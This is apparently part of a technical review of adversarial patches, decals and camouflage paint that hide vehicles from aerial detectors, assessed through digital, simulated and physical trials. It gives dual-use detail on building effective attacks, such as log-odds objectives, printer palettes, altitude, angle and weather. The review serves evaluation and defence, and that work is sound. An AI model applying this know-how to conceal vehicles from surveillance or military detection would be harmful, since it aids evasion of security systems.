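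The fault lay in the objective, which was to lower the model's estimated probability that a pixel belonged to a vehicle. For a typical vehicle pixel outside the patch, the model put the odds at more than 3,000 to 1. At such high odds, changing the patch hardly changes the probability, so the software has almost no information about how to improve the patch. The researchers switched to the logarithm of the odds, which keeps changing even when the model is nearly certain, and also changed how the software chose among the available inks. With the same model, the success rate rose to 0.059, which is still low but about twelve times the earlier figure.

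Two warning signs appeared before the repair. The quantity the software was supposed to minimise had risen by 8% over the run. A patch made for two other models had also done better against this one, scoring 0.039, although an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it. Lian and colleagues' results for YOLOv5n show the same problem. Seven of the nine patches made for other detectors worked better against YOLOv5n than the patch made for it, and an older method also produced a stronger patch. The 84% in the table above therefore probably overstates YOLOv5n's resistance to attack.

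The repair does not help on every model. On another segmentation model, the probability version and the log-odds versions of the objective had nearly the same success, between 0.136 and 0.147. An objective common in the research literature, which rewards wrong labels anywhere in the picture, scored exactly zero on that model because it directed the attack at background far from the truck.

### Is digital success an upper limit?

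Many researchers treat a digital attack with full access to the detector as the worst case for a defender. Woo and Lee write that their white-box setting gives an upper bound on vulnerability, and Zhang and colleagues call digital, white-box attacks the attacker's best case. The reasoning is that printers, weather and lenses can only weaken an adversarial pattern. If that were right, a detector that passed the digital test would not need a physical one.

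The argument does hold in the narrow case of a single picture and a fixed area on the roof. A digital attacker could paste into that area exactly the pixels the camera would record from a printed sheet, so the best possible pasted patch of pixels must do at least as well as the best possible sheet.

Real tests do not meet those conditions. The software can settle on a very poor pattern, as it did in the run that scored 0.005. A real sheet may also cast a shadow or catch the sun, which changes pixels outside the area that the digital test allowed. The digital figure is an average over many cars and random transformations, while a physical trial may happen to use an easy car in helpful light. In Du and colleagues' street trial, a printed roof patch cut the score of one white car in the shade by 80%, compared with an average of 71% in stored pictures. This only hints that the digital average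 is not a true upper limit, because the two figures come from different formulas and one of them describes a single car.

Printed patches usually perform worse than pasted ones, so treating the digital result as a ceiling is a fair rule of thumb, but it doesn't justify skipping a physical test. The ceiling doesn't show how far below it the physical result will fall, or whether two attacks will keep their order. The strips and the roof patch, for example, did not. If the ceiling comes from patches fitted to single frames, it may be 100%, which gives an authority no information.

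### What a success or a failure supports

A successful digital attack proves that some pattern of pixels defeats the detector. This is direct evidence of what an intruder in the image stream could do, provided that the test gave the attacker realistic access and time. For an attack with real objects, it is only a reason to print the pattern and test it, and only if someone could build it. One of Hartnett and colleagues' patches measured 160 by 160 pixels in satellite pictures where each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, so a physical copy would be 48 metres on a side.

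A failed digital attack is harder to interpret, because a robust detector and a bad optimiser both produce a low success rate. Testers can partly distinguish the two by checking that the objective fell during the run and that no patch made for another model does better. They can also use the same software to fit patches to single pictures. If those patches succeed but the general patch fails, as in the 24 frames, the software works and the difficulty is in making one pattern work on every picture. If the single-picture patches also fail, testers should suspect the attack before they credit the detector.

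## Range, angle and weather in calculation and simulation

A printed pattern loses colour and detail to the printer, the air, the lens and the camera's software before it reaches the detector. Testers can calculate some of these losses from the pattern's size and the camera's data sheet. To estimate the rest, they can put the pattern on a vehicle in a virtual scene and photograph it from thousands of positions. Both methods are better at showing where an attack is likely to fail than at showing that it will succeed.

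### Colours a printer can make

Du and colleagues took their printable colours from a fixed list, whereas Shrestha and colleagues measured their own printer. They printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and compared each result with the colour they had requested. The median difference was 14.4 on the CIEDE2000 scale, where a difference of about 1 is just noticeable. The prints were also duller, with average chroma (colour strength) falling by 46%.

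Their generic and printer-colour decals used the same settings except for the colours. The table gives attack success in the simulated aerial views, averaged over three runs with different random starts.

| Model | Output | Generic colours | Measured printer colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | Pixel labels | 0.655 | 0.775 |
| SegFormer-B0 | Pixel labels | 0.106 | 0.147 |
| CLIPSeg, given the words "a car" | Pixel labels | 0.553 | 0.434 |
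| FCOS | Boxes | 0.066 | 0.056 |
| YOLOv8n | Boxes | 0.062 | 0.044 |
| RetinaNet | Boxes | 0.054 | 0.051 |

Restricting the decal to the printer's colours made it stronger against three of the six ordinary segmentation models. For the other three, the runs varied too much to tell. The restriction weakened the attack on CLIPSeg, which looks for whatever object the user names, and on two of the four detectors. The detectors' rates are low in any case, and the unoptimised control accounts for much of each. The high figures for DeepLabv3-R101 should also be read with caution, because that model found only 27% of the vehicles when no attack was present.

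To find out why the printer's colours sometimes helped, Shrestha and colleagues optimised eleven more decals against SegFormer-B0. Making the colours almost twice as strong changed the success rate only from 0.151 to 0.142, and varying the number of inks from 3 to 32 produced no trend. The choice of hues mattered much more. Three palettes with the same number of colours, and similar lightness and strength, had success rates of 0.035, 0.113 and 0.136. Each palette had only one run, so small differences are unreliable, but this spread is three times what different random starts produced. A tester who optimises for one printer could therefore badly misjudge what an opponent with another printer would achieve.

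Limiting the colours is only one part of making a pattern printable. In a separate comparison with a 1.2-metre patch, success against SegFormer-B0 was 0.042 when the optimiser could use any pixels. It fell to 0.001 when the pattern had to be coarse enough for the camera to see, mostly smooth, limited to a set of inks and close to an ordinary cargo design.

### How much of the pattern the camera records

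The ground sample distance is the width of ground that one image pixel covers. Du and colleagues' roof patch measures 1.189 by 0.841 metres, so it covers about 8 by 6 pixels at a ground sample distance of 15 centimetres and 4 by 3 at 30 centimetres. The design file has 200 by 160 pixels. Each image pixel therefore blends about 700 design pixels into a single colour at 15 centimetres and nearly 2,900 at 30 centimetres, where the patch is reduced to about a dozen blocks of colour.

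Shrestha and colleagues express the loss along one side of a patch as

$$\rho = \frac{Rg}{s}$$

Here *R* is the number of design pixels along the side, *g* is the ground sample distance and *s* is the length of the side in metres. Their decal has 256 design pixels across 2 metres, and they planned for a ground sample distance of 5.6 centimetres, so ρ is 7.17. A camera needs at least two image pixels to record one light and one dark stripe. The finest pair of stripes it can record on this decal is therefore about 11 centimetres wide, or 14 design pixels. The researchers blur the pattern accordingly during optimisation, so that the software does not rely on detail the camera cannot record.

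*g* has to be calculated for the image that the detector receives. If software halves the width and height of each frame before passing it on, *g* doubles and so does ρ. The formula measures only lost detail. A patch with a few large blocks of colour might still fool a detector, so a high ρ doesn't prove that a patch is harmless.

Viewing angle reduces the pixel count further. At a nadir angle θ, measured from straight down, a flat roof appears shortened by a factor of cos θ. If the drone stays at height *h*, it is also farther from the vehicle, which shrinks the roof in both directions. For a square decal of side *s* near the middle of the picture, the number of pixels is approximately

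$$N = \left(\frac{fs}{h}\right)^2\cos^3\theta$$

where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. Shrestha and colleagues' virtual camera has a focal length of 711 pixels. From 40 metres straight above, a 2-metre decal covers about 1,260 pixels. At the same height and a nadir angle of 60 degrees it covers about 160, one eighth as many. A drone that approaches at a still shallower angle sees mainly the front or side of the vehicle, where a roof decal covers nothing.

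Haze lowers the contrast between the pattern's light and dark areas. In the usual approximation, contrast falls exponentially with distance, and a common definition of visibility is the distance at which 2% remains. If visibility is 2 kilometres, a pattern keeps 89% of its contrast at 60 metres but only 14% at one kilometre. Haze this thick would therefore have had little effect on the published trials from 40 and 60 metres, but it could matter a great deal at the kilometre or so from which Ukrainian drones now recognise targets. Haze also lowers the vehicle's contrast with its background, so it can impair the detector as well as the attack.

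Next, the camera's software balances the colours, removes noise, sharpens edges and compresses the image. Wei and colleagues studied this stage in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* (2024) and, according to Woo and Lee, showed that differences between cameras can strongly affect how reliably a patch works. A test report should therefore name the camera and its software version as well as the detector, because a routine camera update could change the result of an attack even if the model stays the same.

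### Altitude and angle in a simulated city

Shrestha and colleagues measured the combined effect of several of these losses in a city built with a game engine. Their virtual camera photographed ten civilian vehicles from heights of about 20 to 60 metres, at angles from straight down to 70 degrees and from eight directions. They optimised the decals on seven vehicles, and the other three appear in the 2,534 test views. The rates below are for the decal with measured printer colours against SegFormer-B0, one of the segmentation models. These rates cover only views from almost straight above in which the model detected the vehicle without an attack. The pixel widths were calculated from the focal length and the middle of each altitude band.

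| Altitude | Width of decal in the picture | Views | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 58 pixels | 68 | 0.691 |
| 30–40 m | 41 pixels | 55 | 0.182 |
| 40–50 m | 32 pixels | 60 | 0.067 |
| 50–63 m | 25 pixels | 55 | 0.036 |

The decal succeeded in 47 of 68 views in the lowest height band and 2 of 55 in the highest. It covers the same share of a given roof at every height, so a change in coverage can't explain the drop. Shrestha and colleagues attribute it to the loss of fine detail, which is plausible but doesn't easily explain the steepest fall, between the two lowest bands. They designed the pattern for a ground sample distance that their camera reaches at about 40 metres, so nearly all the detail should have survived in both bands. The size of the vehicle in the frame, or the mix of vehicles in each band, may also have contributed. Because the test used only three vehicles,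 the direction of the effect is much more certain than the individual rates.

The results for each angle include all altitudes. The second column uses the cos³ θ formula to show the decal's pixel count as a share of its count from straight above at the same altitude.

| Nadir angle | Relative pixel count | Views | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10° | 99% | 357 | 0.289 |
| 10–20° | 90% | 217 | 0.226 |
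| 20–30° | 74% | 192 | 0.172 |
| 30–40° | 55% | 394 | 0.074 |
| 40–50° | 35% | 328 | 0.040 |
| 50–60° | 19% | 228 | 0.009 |
| 60–70° | 8% | 80 | 0.000 |

Success fell faster than the pixel count. Between 30 and 40 degrees, the decal still had over half its pixels, but the attack worked only about a quarter as often as it did from above. One likely reason is that the researchers had optimised the decal only on views within 8 degrees of straight down. An attacker who expected drones to approach from the side could train on side views instead, so the zero success rate beyond 60 degrees may not apply to other roof decals.

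Training an attack on more varied views can make it much more effective. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes clothing designed to hide people from drones. Varying the person's size in the picture during optimisation raised digital attack success against the detector Faster R-CNN from 59% to 93%. The study covered people, viewed from camera angles close to the horizontal, so the figures don't carry over to trucks seen from above. However, the results show that when attack success falls with range, the attacker's choice of training pictures may be as much a cause as the physics.

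Time of day had a smaller effect than position in the simulated city. In clear weather, success was 0.174 in the morning, 0.118 at midday and 0.108 in the evening. Vehicle type also mattered. On the box truck, the decal usually helped SegFormer-B0, which tends to miss much of the truck's large blank body. Any object on the roof gives the model something to recognise, and even a plain grey square improved its outline of the truck in 96% of views.

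These rates are all for a model that labels pixels. The four detectors that draw boxes showed no clear trend with angle. Attack success against them stayed between 0 and 0.11, and for two of them it rose at angles above 55 degrees. Against RetinaNet, the decal scored 0.032 at 15 degrees and the unoptimised control scored 0.026. At 65 degrees, the scores were 0.055 and 0.054. The decal barely worked on these detectors at any angle, so there was almost no effect for distance or angle to reduce. It would therefore be a mistake to quote the fall from 0.691 to 0.036 as the range limit of an attack on a detector.

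### Weather without an attack

Two studies, one by Du and colleagues and one by Woo and Lee, simulated weather with image filters. Their software pastes a patch into a stored photograph and then alters the whole picture, so the weather affects both the patch and the street. Woo and Lee's software gives each picture one of seven treatments at random: brighter, darker, snow, rain, fog, autumn colours or no change. For rain, it draws grey streaks, blurs the picture and darkens it by 30%. For fog, it adds translucent white discs.

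These filters cut the detector's mean average precision from 56.22% to 34.15% on pictures without a patch. The next table shows the results with the roof patches added.

| Pattern on the roof | mAP, original pictures | mAP, simulated weather |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.22% | 34.15% |
| Random | 20.01% | 16.48% |
| Optimised without weather effects | 5.98% | 7.07% |

Comparing only the first figure, 56.22%, with the last, 7.07%, overstates the patch's effect, because weather accounts for 22 of the 49 points lost. A random pattern would have removed another 18, and the optimised design adds only 9. These shares depend on the order of the calculation, since the effects overlap, but in any order the patch accounts for less than the full 49 points.

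To separate weather failures from attack failures, a tester needs results in clear and bad weather, each with and without the patch. In an invented example, a detector finds 90 of 100 trucks on a clear day and 60 of them in fog. Once the trucks carry patches, it finds 45 of those 60 in fog and no others. The attack success rate in fog is 15 out of 60, or 25%. Using the 90 clear-day detections as the base would give 50%, because it would wrongly count as attack successes the 30 trucks that the detector missed in fog without patches.

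The two failures need different remedies. More training pictures of fog, or a thermal camera, may help the detector find the 30 trucks but do nothing about the patch. The authority also needs the combined figure of 45 out of 100, because an opponent can wait for fog before moving.

Both teams also trained patches with these effects. The table gives the average objectness reduction rate (AORR) in simulated weather. A higher AORR means a stronger attack.

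| Study and pattern | Trained without weather | Trained with weather | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, roof, side street | 61.5% | 55.8% | 30.3% |
| Du and colleagues, roof, car park | 76.8% | 69.3% | 29.4% |
| Woo and Lee, roof, side street | 64.1% | 54.4% | 34.8% |
| Woo and Lee, strips around the car | 78.0% | 71.8% | 10.7% |
| Woo and Lee, strips on two sides | 62.4% | 59.4% | 28.5% |

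In every row, the patch trained without weather effects did better in bad weather than the patch trained with them. Woo and Lee suggest that fog, rain and large changes in brightness push the optimiser towards different patterns, so it settles on a blander one. Du and colleagues noticed that their weather-trained patches were dimmer than the others. Woo and Lee's patches ranked in the opposite order on mean average precision, so a tester should try both kinds.

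The filters are also a rough substitute for real weather. The fog filter does not account for distance. The software darkens a picture by multiplying its lightness by a random number between 0 and 1, so about one darkened picture in ten keeps less than a tenth of its lightness. Snow, fog and autumn colours appear equally often, which matches no real climate. Woo and Lee add that their tests leave out moving shadows and partial cover from trees and buildings. The 34.15% figure shows that weather can seriously impair detection without any attack, but it does not predict how the detector would perform on a rainy day.

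### Painted vehicles in driving simulators

Researchers usually develop adversarial camouflage in a simulator because repainting a real car for each trial would be slow and expensive. The software wraps a pattern around a 3D model of the vehicle, renders it from many positions, and adjusts the pattern, much as it would a patch, to lower the detector's score.

Distance makes the paint pattern harder to optimise because a distant car fills few pixels, so most points on its surface get no correction, whereas a picture of a nearby car can be used to correct much of the paint. Views from different sides can also require opposite changes to the same area. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025, a different team from Liang, Luo and Yuan) addresses both problems. Its method copies each correction to neighbouring points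 on the surface, then handles the most difficult views first and removes the parts of later corrections that repeat or oppose earlier ones.

They tested the result on a simulated Audi in CARLA, an open driving simulator, against YOLOv3. Elevation in the table is measured up from the horizontal, so an elevation of 60 degrees is a nadir angle of 30 degrees. RAUCA is an earlier camouflage method from 2024.

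| Elevation angle | AP, ordinary paint | AP, RAUCA | AP, Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 97.6% | 38.7% | 12.5% |
| 20° | 99.8% | 13.3% | 0% |
| 45° | 85.4% | 1.7% | 0% |
| 60° | 45.3% | 0% | 0% |

Liang and colleagues say the attack is harder from ground level because the tyres and other unpainted parts are still visible to the detector. From higher up, the paint cuts the detection rate to zero, but at 60 degrees the detector does badly even on an ordinary car, probably because it was trained on everyday photographs, which rarely show cars from above. A military detector trained on drone footage would detect ordinary cars at a much higher rate, and the paint might not reduce that rate to zero.

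The attack stayed strong at every distance tested. Average precision under attack rose only from 1.2% at 5 metres to 3.9% at 15 metres, while an ordinary car scored between 60 and 91%. Those distances are far shorter than the ranges at which drones search for vehicles, and even 15 metres is less than the lowest altitude in Shrestha and colleagues' city.

Liang and colleagues' paint kept the detector's average precision between 1.9 and 5.3% in five kinds of light and weather, with the highest figure in noon glare. The averages suggest that the team varied one condition at a time, starting from a car at 10 metres at sunset, so the tests don't show what happens when conditions are combined, such as fog at 15 metres.

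Their figures for FCA, an older camouflage, show again why a tester needs a baseline for each kind of weather. FCA was slightly weaker in fog than at noon, even though the detector's average precision with FCA was lower in fog (59.8%, compared with 67.0% at noon). Fog also lowered the score for an ordinary car, to 79.0% from 92.3% at noon. With FCA, the detector therefore kept 76% of its score for an ordinary car in fog and 73% at noon.

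CARLA's lighting and materials are simplified. *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of 3D Gaussian splatting to create a more realistic scene that can also be relit. Splatting represents an object as a cloud of small, soft-edged blobs fitted to photographs from many sides. The standard method stores colour and light together, so a point on a door can have one colour from the left and another from the right. An optimiser can therefore design paint that changes with the viewing position, which ordinary paint cannot do. *R-PGA* gives each blob a fixed surface colour and properties such as roughness and metallic sheen, and calculates the light separately.

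They tested each camouflage on 4,320 CARLA pictures that combined six kinds of weather, four distances from 5 to 20 metres, ten camera pitches from level to straight down, and eighteen directions. Their own camouflage cut YOLOv3's average precision from 52.5% to 2.3%, and the average over six detectors from 61.3% to 6.8%. Without the relighting component, the six-detector average fell only to 12.6%, so realistic light seems to have helped. The attack was far weaker on two large general-purpose vision models, cutting average precision from 93.9% to 67.5% on GLIP and from 89.9% to 74.2% on DINO.

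These tests also included Liang and colleagues' camouflage, which left YOLOv3 with 12.1% average precision, compared with 2.2% in their own tests. Both sets of tests used the same detector and simulator, but the newer ones covered steeper angles, longer distances and different weather. Even on an ordinary car, the detector scored only 52.5% in the newer tests, compared with 90.2% in the earlier ones. An attack's success rate in a simulator therefore depends heavily on which views the tester includes.

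Lou and colleagues found that three earlier camouflages failed at mostly the same viewing directions and pitches, whatever the pattern. They attribute this to the vehicle's shape and its unpainted parts. Their software records these difficult views and trains on them more often, instead of minimising a simple average. A tester can use the same kind of record to find the approaches from which a drone is most likely to detect a camouflaged vehicle.

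### Whether to trust the simulator

The strongest argument for simulation is that it allows fair comparisons. Between two flights the sun moves, clouds pass and the pilot takes a slightly different path, so a difference in results between two patterns may come from the conditions. A simulator can photograph both patterns from exactly the same place and in the same light. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for physical attacks, makes this argument. As Shrestha and colleagues summarise it, published comparisons are often mismatched because testers can't strictly control outdoor conditions, and simulation can supply matched ones. A simulator can also produce thousands of views that no test budget would cover outdoors.

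But results obtained under identical simulated conditions may not hold for real vehicles. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), a team that includes US Army researchers, point out in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* that simulators offer only a limited set of vehicle shapes and scenes, and that camouflage optimised there may be hard to use on real vehicles because real scenes look different. They instead use an image generator to repaint vehicles in real photographs. In aerial pictures of New Zealand with a ground sample distance of 12.5 centimetres, repainting cars to match their immediate surroundings cut Faster R-CNN's average precision from 98.3% to 18.3%.

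The pictures are real, but the generator makes a new paint job for each one. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model the vehicle's three-dimensional shape, its materials or changes in viewpoint. The 18.3% therefore doesn't measure whether a single coat of paint would keep working as a drone flies past, which a simulator can test.

An authority that relies on simulated results needs evidence that the simulator is accurate, starting with its geometry. Shrestha and colleagues placed nine large markers in their virtual city and checked whether each appeared in the image where calculation predicted. The simulator used different coordinate systems for objects and the camera, and the two differed by almost exactly 40 metres in height. After they corrected this, the average error was less than one pixel. Without the check, every altitude in their study could have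 been badly wrong. However, the check doesn't test whether the virtual paint, shadows and sensor noise look real, and their small trial with printed decals could not establish how well the simulated success rates carry over to the real world.

A harder test is whether attacks rank in the same order in simulation as they do with a real camera. Lou and colleagues printed several camouflages as stickers for a 1:24 scale model car and took about 1,200 photographs of each. The table gives YOLOv3's average precision, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. ACTIVE is a camouflage method from 2023.

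| Camouflage | CARLA | Model car, strong light | Model car, normal light | Model car, low light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 91% | 92% |
| ACTIVE | 19% | 35% | 24% | 40% |
| Liang and colleagues | 12% | 64% | 23% | 82% |
| Lou and colleagues | 2% | 30% | 18% | 36% |

Lou and colleagues' camouflage was the strongest of these in both settings, but the next two swapped ranks between them. Liang and colleagues' paint beat ACTIVE in CARLA and roughly matched it on the model car in normal light, but hardly worked in low light. The detector found the plain car equally well in all three kinds of light, so the change must come from the light's effect on the camouflage. An authority with only the CARLA figures would have chosen the wrong one of those two as the greater threat.

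The reversal doesn't prove that CARLA is at fault, because the two tests used different conditions. The photographs covered only two pitch angles, and their distances correspond to about 5 to 12 metres for a full-size car. A model car with stickers also only approximates a painted vehicle outdoors. To test the simulator, a team would have to recreate a real site and flight in it, then compare the detector's real and simulated results on plain vehicles and a few known patterns, at the same heights and angles and in the same light. Agreement at 30 to 60 metres in sunshine would support using the simulator for other patterns in those conditions, but not in fog at a kilometre.

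## Printed patterns in front of real cameras

A simulator cannot establish whether a printed pattern will still fool a detector outdoors. Testers have tried printed patterns with model vehicles photographed at close range and with full-size cars filmed from above. Two of the full-size trials seem to contradict each other. In one, a sheet of paper on a car's roof cut the detector's score by up to 80%, while in the other the researchers found no video frame in which their patches worked.

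### Scale models

Model tests rely on a simple rule of photography. The length of a vehicle in a picture, in pixels, is

$$L_{\text{px}}=\frac{fL}{d}$$

where *L* is the vehicle's real length, *d* is its distance from the camera and *f* is the focal length in pixels. Dividing both *L* and *d* by 24 leaves the result unchanged. A 4.5-metre car seen from 30 metres therefore fills as many pixels as a 19-centimetre model seen from 1.25 metres. A decal printed at the same scale covers the same share of the roof, and the camera can look down at the model from any angle that a drone might use.

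Shrestha and colleagues use this argument to justify their test with model vehicles, but they point out that other conditions do not scale down with the model. Its surface reflects light differently from that of a full-size vehicle, there is hardly any air between it and the camera, and the camera does not move as a drone does. A printer's dots also stay the same size, so on a 1:24 model they are 24 times larger relative to the car. Clear air and a steady camera preserve more of the pattern than a real flight would, but the coarser printing preserves less of it than full-size printing would. Testers therefore can't assume that a model test overstates the attack's effect.

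In one of two small tests of their aircraft patches, Lian and colleagues photographed the patches and placed the photographed versions on aircraft in a stored aerial picture. The detector's confidence in several aircraft fell sharply, by as much as 1.00, the whole scale. This test covers the losses from reproducing and photographing a pattern, but not the effects of sunlight on a fuselage or of the camera's position.

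In the other test, the researchers put patches on model aircraft and photographed them from several angles and distances. They used coarse patterns of only 50 by 50 pixels because they expected simple designs to degrade less when printed and photographed. They report that the attack worked on most of the model aircraft, but they published example pictures instead of a success rate. Readers can't tell whether "most" means six in ten or nine in ten, or how often the detector would have missed the aircraft without a patch.

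Lou and colleagues did obtain rates from their photographs of a 1:24 model car, described above. One older camouflage hardly worked in low light, which shows how much lighting can matter at this scale.

Shrestha and colleagues ran a smaller but better controlled test. They printed the decal with measured printer colours at model scale, fixed it to two die-cast vehicles, and took 24 pairs of photographs in three kinds of light, indoors and on a driveway. Each pair shows the same vehicle with and without the decal, photographed seconds apart from the same position, so a change in the light or the camera is very unlikely to explain a difference between the two. They tested the decal on RetinaNet, the detector whose weights they had used to design it.

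| Altitude for a full-size vehicle | Pairs | Detected without the decal | Missed with the decal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.7–49.0 m | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| Below 19 m | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The decal's only success came from the closest camera position, where the vehicle's score fell from 0.570 to 0.356. Shrestha and colleagues left the three closest pairs out of their main result because their simulation did not cover such low altitudes, and they would have done so even if the attack had failed there. The success fits the simulated results, in which the decal worked best at low altitudes. However, the detector's confidence in this vehicle was not high even without the decal, and one success in two attempts is weak evidence of the success rate.

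In the other 21 pairs, the decal barely changed the detector's confidence. Confidence fell by an average of 0.024, and nearly all of that came from one of the seven camera positions, where it fell by 0.150. At each of the other six, it fell by at most about 0.011. Even so, 21 failures are too few to rule out a true success rate as high as 13%.

The failures are also weak evidence of how much an attack loses in printing. In simulation, this decal had done little better against RetinaNet than an ordinary cargo design, so it had almost no effect to lose. To measure the loss, a tester would have to print a pattern that clearly works in stored images. The researchers also put the decal, which they had designed for roofs, on a pickup's cargo bed and photographed it only from almost straight above.

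Their account of what went wrong is useful to anyone planning a similar test. They had meant to calculate the camera's position from a printed frame of markers, but someone had reassembled the frame incorrectly, making its width 0.55 times its height instead of square. They instead recovered the distances from the known length of each model, by rearranging the formula above to *d* = *fL*/*L*<sub>px</sub>. They also found four faults in their measuring software, each of which had produced a believable wrong number without an error message. One replaced the camera's real field of view with an assumed one.

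Shrestha and colleagues had also designed the decal against the segmentation model SegFormer-B0, but they could not test it on the photographs and report no success rate for it. SegFormer-B0 outlined the vehicle well enough to count in only 5 of the 24 photographs without a decal, and at the closest position it found almost nothing. Either the model vehicles filled too much of the frame or their surfaces looked too unlike the rendered vehicles in its training pictures. A tester who had photographed only the vehicles with decals could easily have mistaken SegFormer-B0's failure for a very effective attack.

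### Three cars in a street and a car park

Du and colleagues tested their attack on full-size cars. Earlier attacks on vehicle detectors had been tested only in simulators and on toy cars. The researchers returned to the two places where they had collected their training pictures. They filmed one, a side street, from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and the other, a car park, from a drone at 60 metres.

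The researchers used a grey, a white and a blue car and two kinds of printed pattern. These were the roof patch and a set of three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, laid on the ground around three sides of the car. The strips have a practical advantage for the attacker because the driver can park between them without anyone having to alter the car.

The table gives all eleven results. Each is an objectness score ratio (OSR), the average score with the pattern divided by the average score without it, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

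| Place | Car | Pattern | Light | Motion | OSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street | Grey | Roof | Sun and shade | Moving | 0.343 |
| Street | Grey | Roof | Sun | Parked | 0.251 |
| Street | Grey | Roof | Shade | Parked | 0.255 |
| Street | Grey | Strips | Sun | Parked | 0.429 |
| Street | White | Roof | Sun and shade | Moving | 0.286 |
| Street | White | Roof | Sun | Parked | 0.285 |
| Street | White | Roof | Shade | Parked | 0.197 |
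| Street | White | Strips | Sun | Parked | 0.748 |
| Car park | Grey | Roof | Sun | Parked | 0.509 |
| Car park | Blue | Roof | Shade | Parked | 0.208 |
| Car park | White | Roof | Sun | Parked | 0.746 |

A car that normally scores 0.9 drops below a threshold of 0.5 once the ratio is under about 0.56. By that standard, nine of the eleven patterns would have hidden the car in an average frame, though individual frames may differ. The two that failed were on or around the white car in the sun.

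On the street, the roof patch worked in every condition the team tried. Sunlight barely affected the attack on the grey car and weakened it somewhat on the white one. Movement weakened the attack on the grey car, but the ratio for the white car was the same whether it was moving or standing in the sun. With so few recordings, the exact position of the patch or of a cloud could explain these small differences.

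The car park results vary far more, and their causes are harder to separate. The blue car had the strongest result, but it was also the only car in the shade, and the detector scored it lower than the others even without a patch. Du and colleagues could not test every combination of car, light and movement because they needed approval from the aviation authority and enough people on site, and they could not control the weather.

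There was also little video. At 25 frames a second, the 7,351 frames from the two places come to just under five minutes, and the street footage without patterns lasts 21 seconds. That is hardly enough to show both cars in sun, in shade and moving for more than a few seconds each, so some of the street ratios may compare patterned frames in one condition with clean frames in another.

Example pictures can make an attack look more effective than it is on average. Du and colleagues show a car on a street whose score falls from 0.914 to 0.288 when strips surround it. That ratio of 0.32 is clearly better for the attacker than either average for strips in the table.

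### No printed control

Du and colleagues report testing random patterns only in stored images, not in print. Without a printed random pattern for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the fall in score came from the design and how much from having a sheet of paper on the roof.

The digital controls give a rough idea of how much the patterns' design mattered. In stored pictures of the street, a random roof pattern lowered the score by 29% on average. The printed roof patches there lowered it by 66 to 80%, so their design probably caused much of the drop. The evidence that design mattered is weaker for the white car in the car park. The printed patch lowered its score by only 25%, while a random pattern lowered scores by 51% in stored pictures of the same car park. The strips around the white car also lowered its score by only 25%, compared with 22% for random strips in stored pictures.

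These comparisons mix an average over many cars with results for one car, and the two kinds of test use different formulas, so they cannot show that the two weak patterns were useless. A control would have settled the question for each car and required only one more sheet of paper and a few more minutes of filming.

A missing control matters less to an authority that only wants to know whether paper on a roof can hide a car from its detector. On the street, it clearly could. The control becomes important when the authority has to choose a remedy. If any bright sheet hides the car, the developers need training pictures of cars with loads and covers on their roofs, because training only on optimised patches might not fix that weakness.

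### Two reversals of the digital ranking

The strips were the stronger attack in stored pictures, but the roof patch was stronger in the street. The fairest comparison is between parked cars in the sun. The grey car kept 25% of its score with the roof patch and 43% with the strips, while the white car kept 29% with the patch and 75% with the strips. The roof patch lowered the score more on both cars, but these are only two comparisons, in one street.

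Woo and Lee attribute the reversal to the strips' need for exact placement. The strips work by changing the car's surroundings, such as the road texture, the shadows and the contrast at the car's edge. Outdoors, a small error in laying the paper or parking the car changes how the strips and the car line up in the image, and nearby objects may partly cover them.

Du and colleagues' description of their method supports this explanation. During optimisation, their software resized and rotated the pattern, but the listed transformations do not include moving it sideways. The strips are also little more than one pixel wide if one pixel covers 15 centimetres of ground, as in the detector's training images. An error of 10 centimetres then shifts a strip by half its width. The roof patch, at roughly 8 by 6 pixels, has more room for error.

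Shadows may also have contributed. The team filmed the strips only in sunlight, when a car can shade the paper on one side. No one has tested these explanations separately. A simple way to separate them would be to move the strips by 10 or 20 centimetres in the stored pictures and see whether the score recovers.

The reversal also depends partly on the measure. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, the strips reduced objectness more, but the roof patch was already slightly ahead on mean average precision, which it cut to 5.98%, against 7.46% for the strips. Du and colleagues found the strips stronger on both measures.

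The patches' relative strength in the two places also reversed between the digital and physical tests. In stored pictures, the roof patch for the car park lowered scores by 88%, compared with 71% for the street patch. In sunlight, the printed patch lowered the grey car's score by 75% in the street but 49% in the car park, and the white car's by 71% and 25%.

Something other than distance must have weakened the printed patch in the car park, perhaps glare, the printed colours or the choice of cars. The drone flew 20 metres higher than the balcony, but the stored pictures of the car park were taken from the drone's height, so the digital test had already allowed for the smaller patch. An authority that relied on the digital figures would have expected the car park to be the more dangerous of the two places.

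### One field trial in two papers

Woo and Lee's 2026 paper includes a table of results for printed patches, and all eleven values match Du and colleagues' to three decimal places. Its video frame counts, 5,225 for the street and 2,126 for the car park, are also exactly the sums of Du and colleagues' frames with and without patterns. A new trial would not reproduce eleven outdoor averages so precisely.

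The caption of Woo and Lee's table credits Du and colleagues, but the surrounding text describes the filming as part of the experiment, with cars "under our control". A reader who skips the caption could easily mistake the filming for a second trial. Woo and Lee's new evidence is digital and consists of the repeated tests on stored images, the two-strip layout, and the comparison of smoothness settings.

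Shrestha and colleagues count the recordings twice. They cite Du and colleagues as showing that attacks carry over to the physical world, then cite Woo and Lee and the RAND desert trial as two independent studies that point to a gap between digital and physical results. The same few minutes of video are therefore used as evidence both for carry-over and for a gap. Without the repetition, the case for a general gap rests on the desert trial and one reading of Du and colleagues' figures.

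In Wang and colleagues' study, a printed roof patch lowered a car's average score almost exactly as much as a pasted one. This result may not be fully independent either, because both studies' test sets contain 63 pictures of a street from one fixed position. The matching number could be a coincidence, but anyone combining the two results should first check whether the test sets share pictures.

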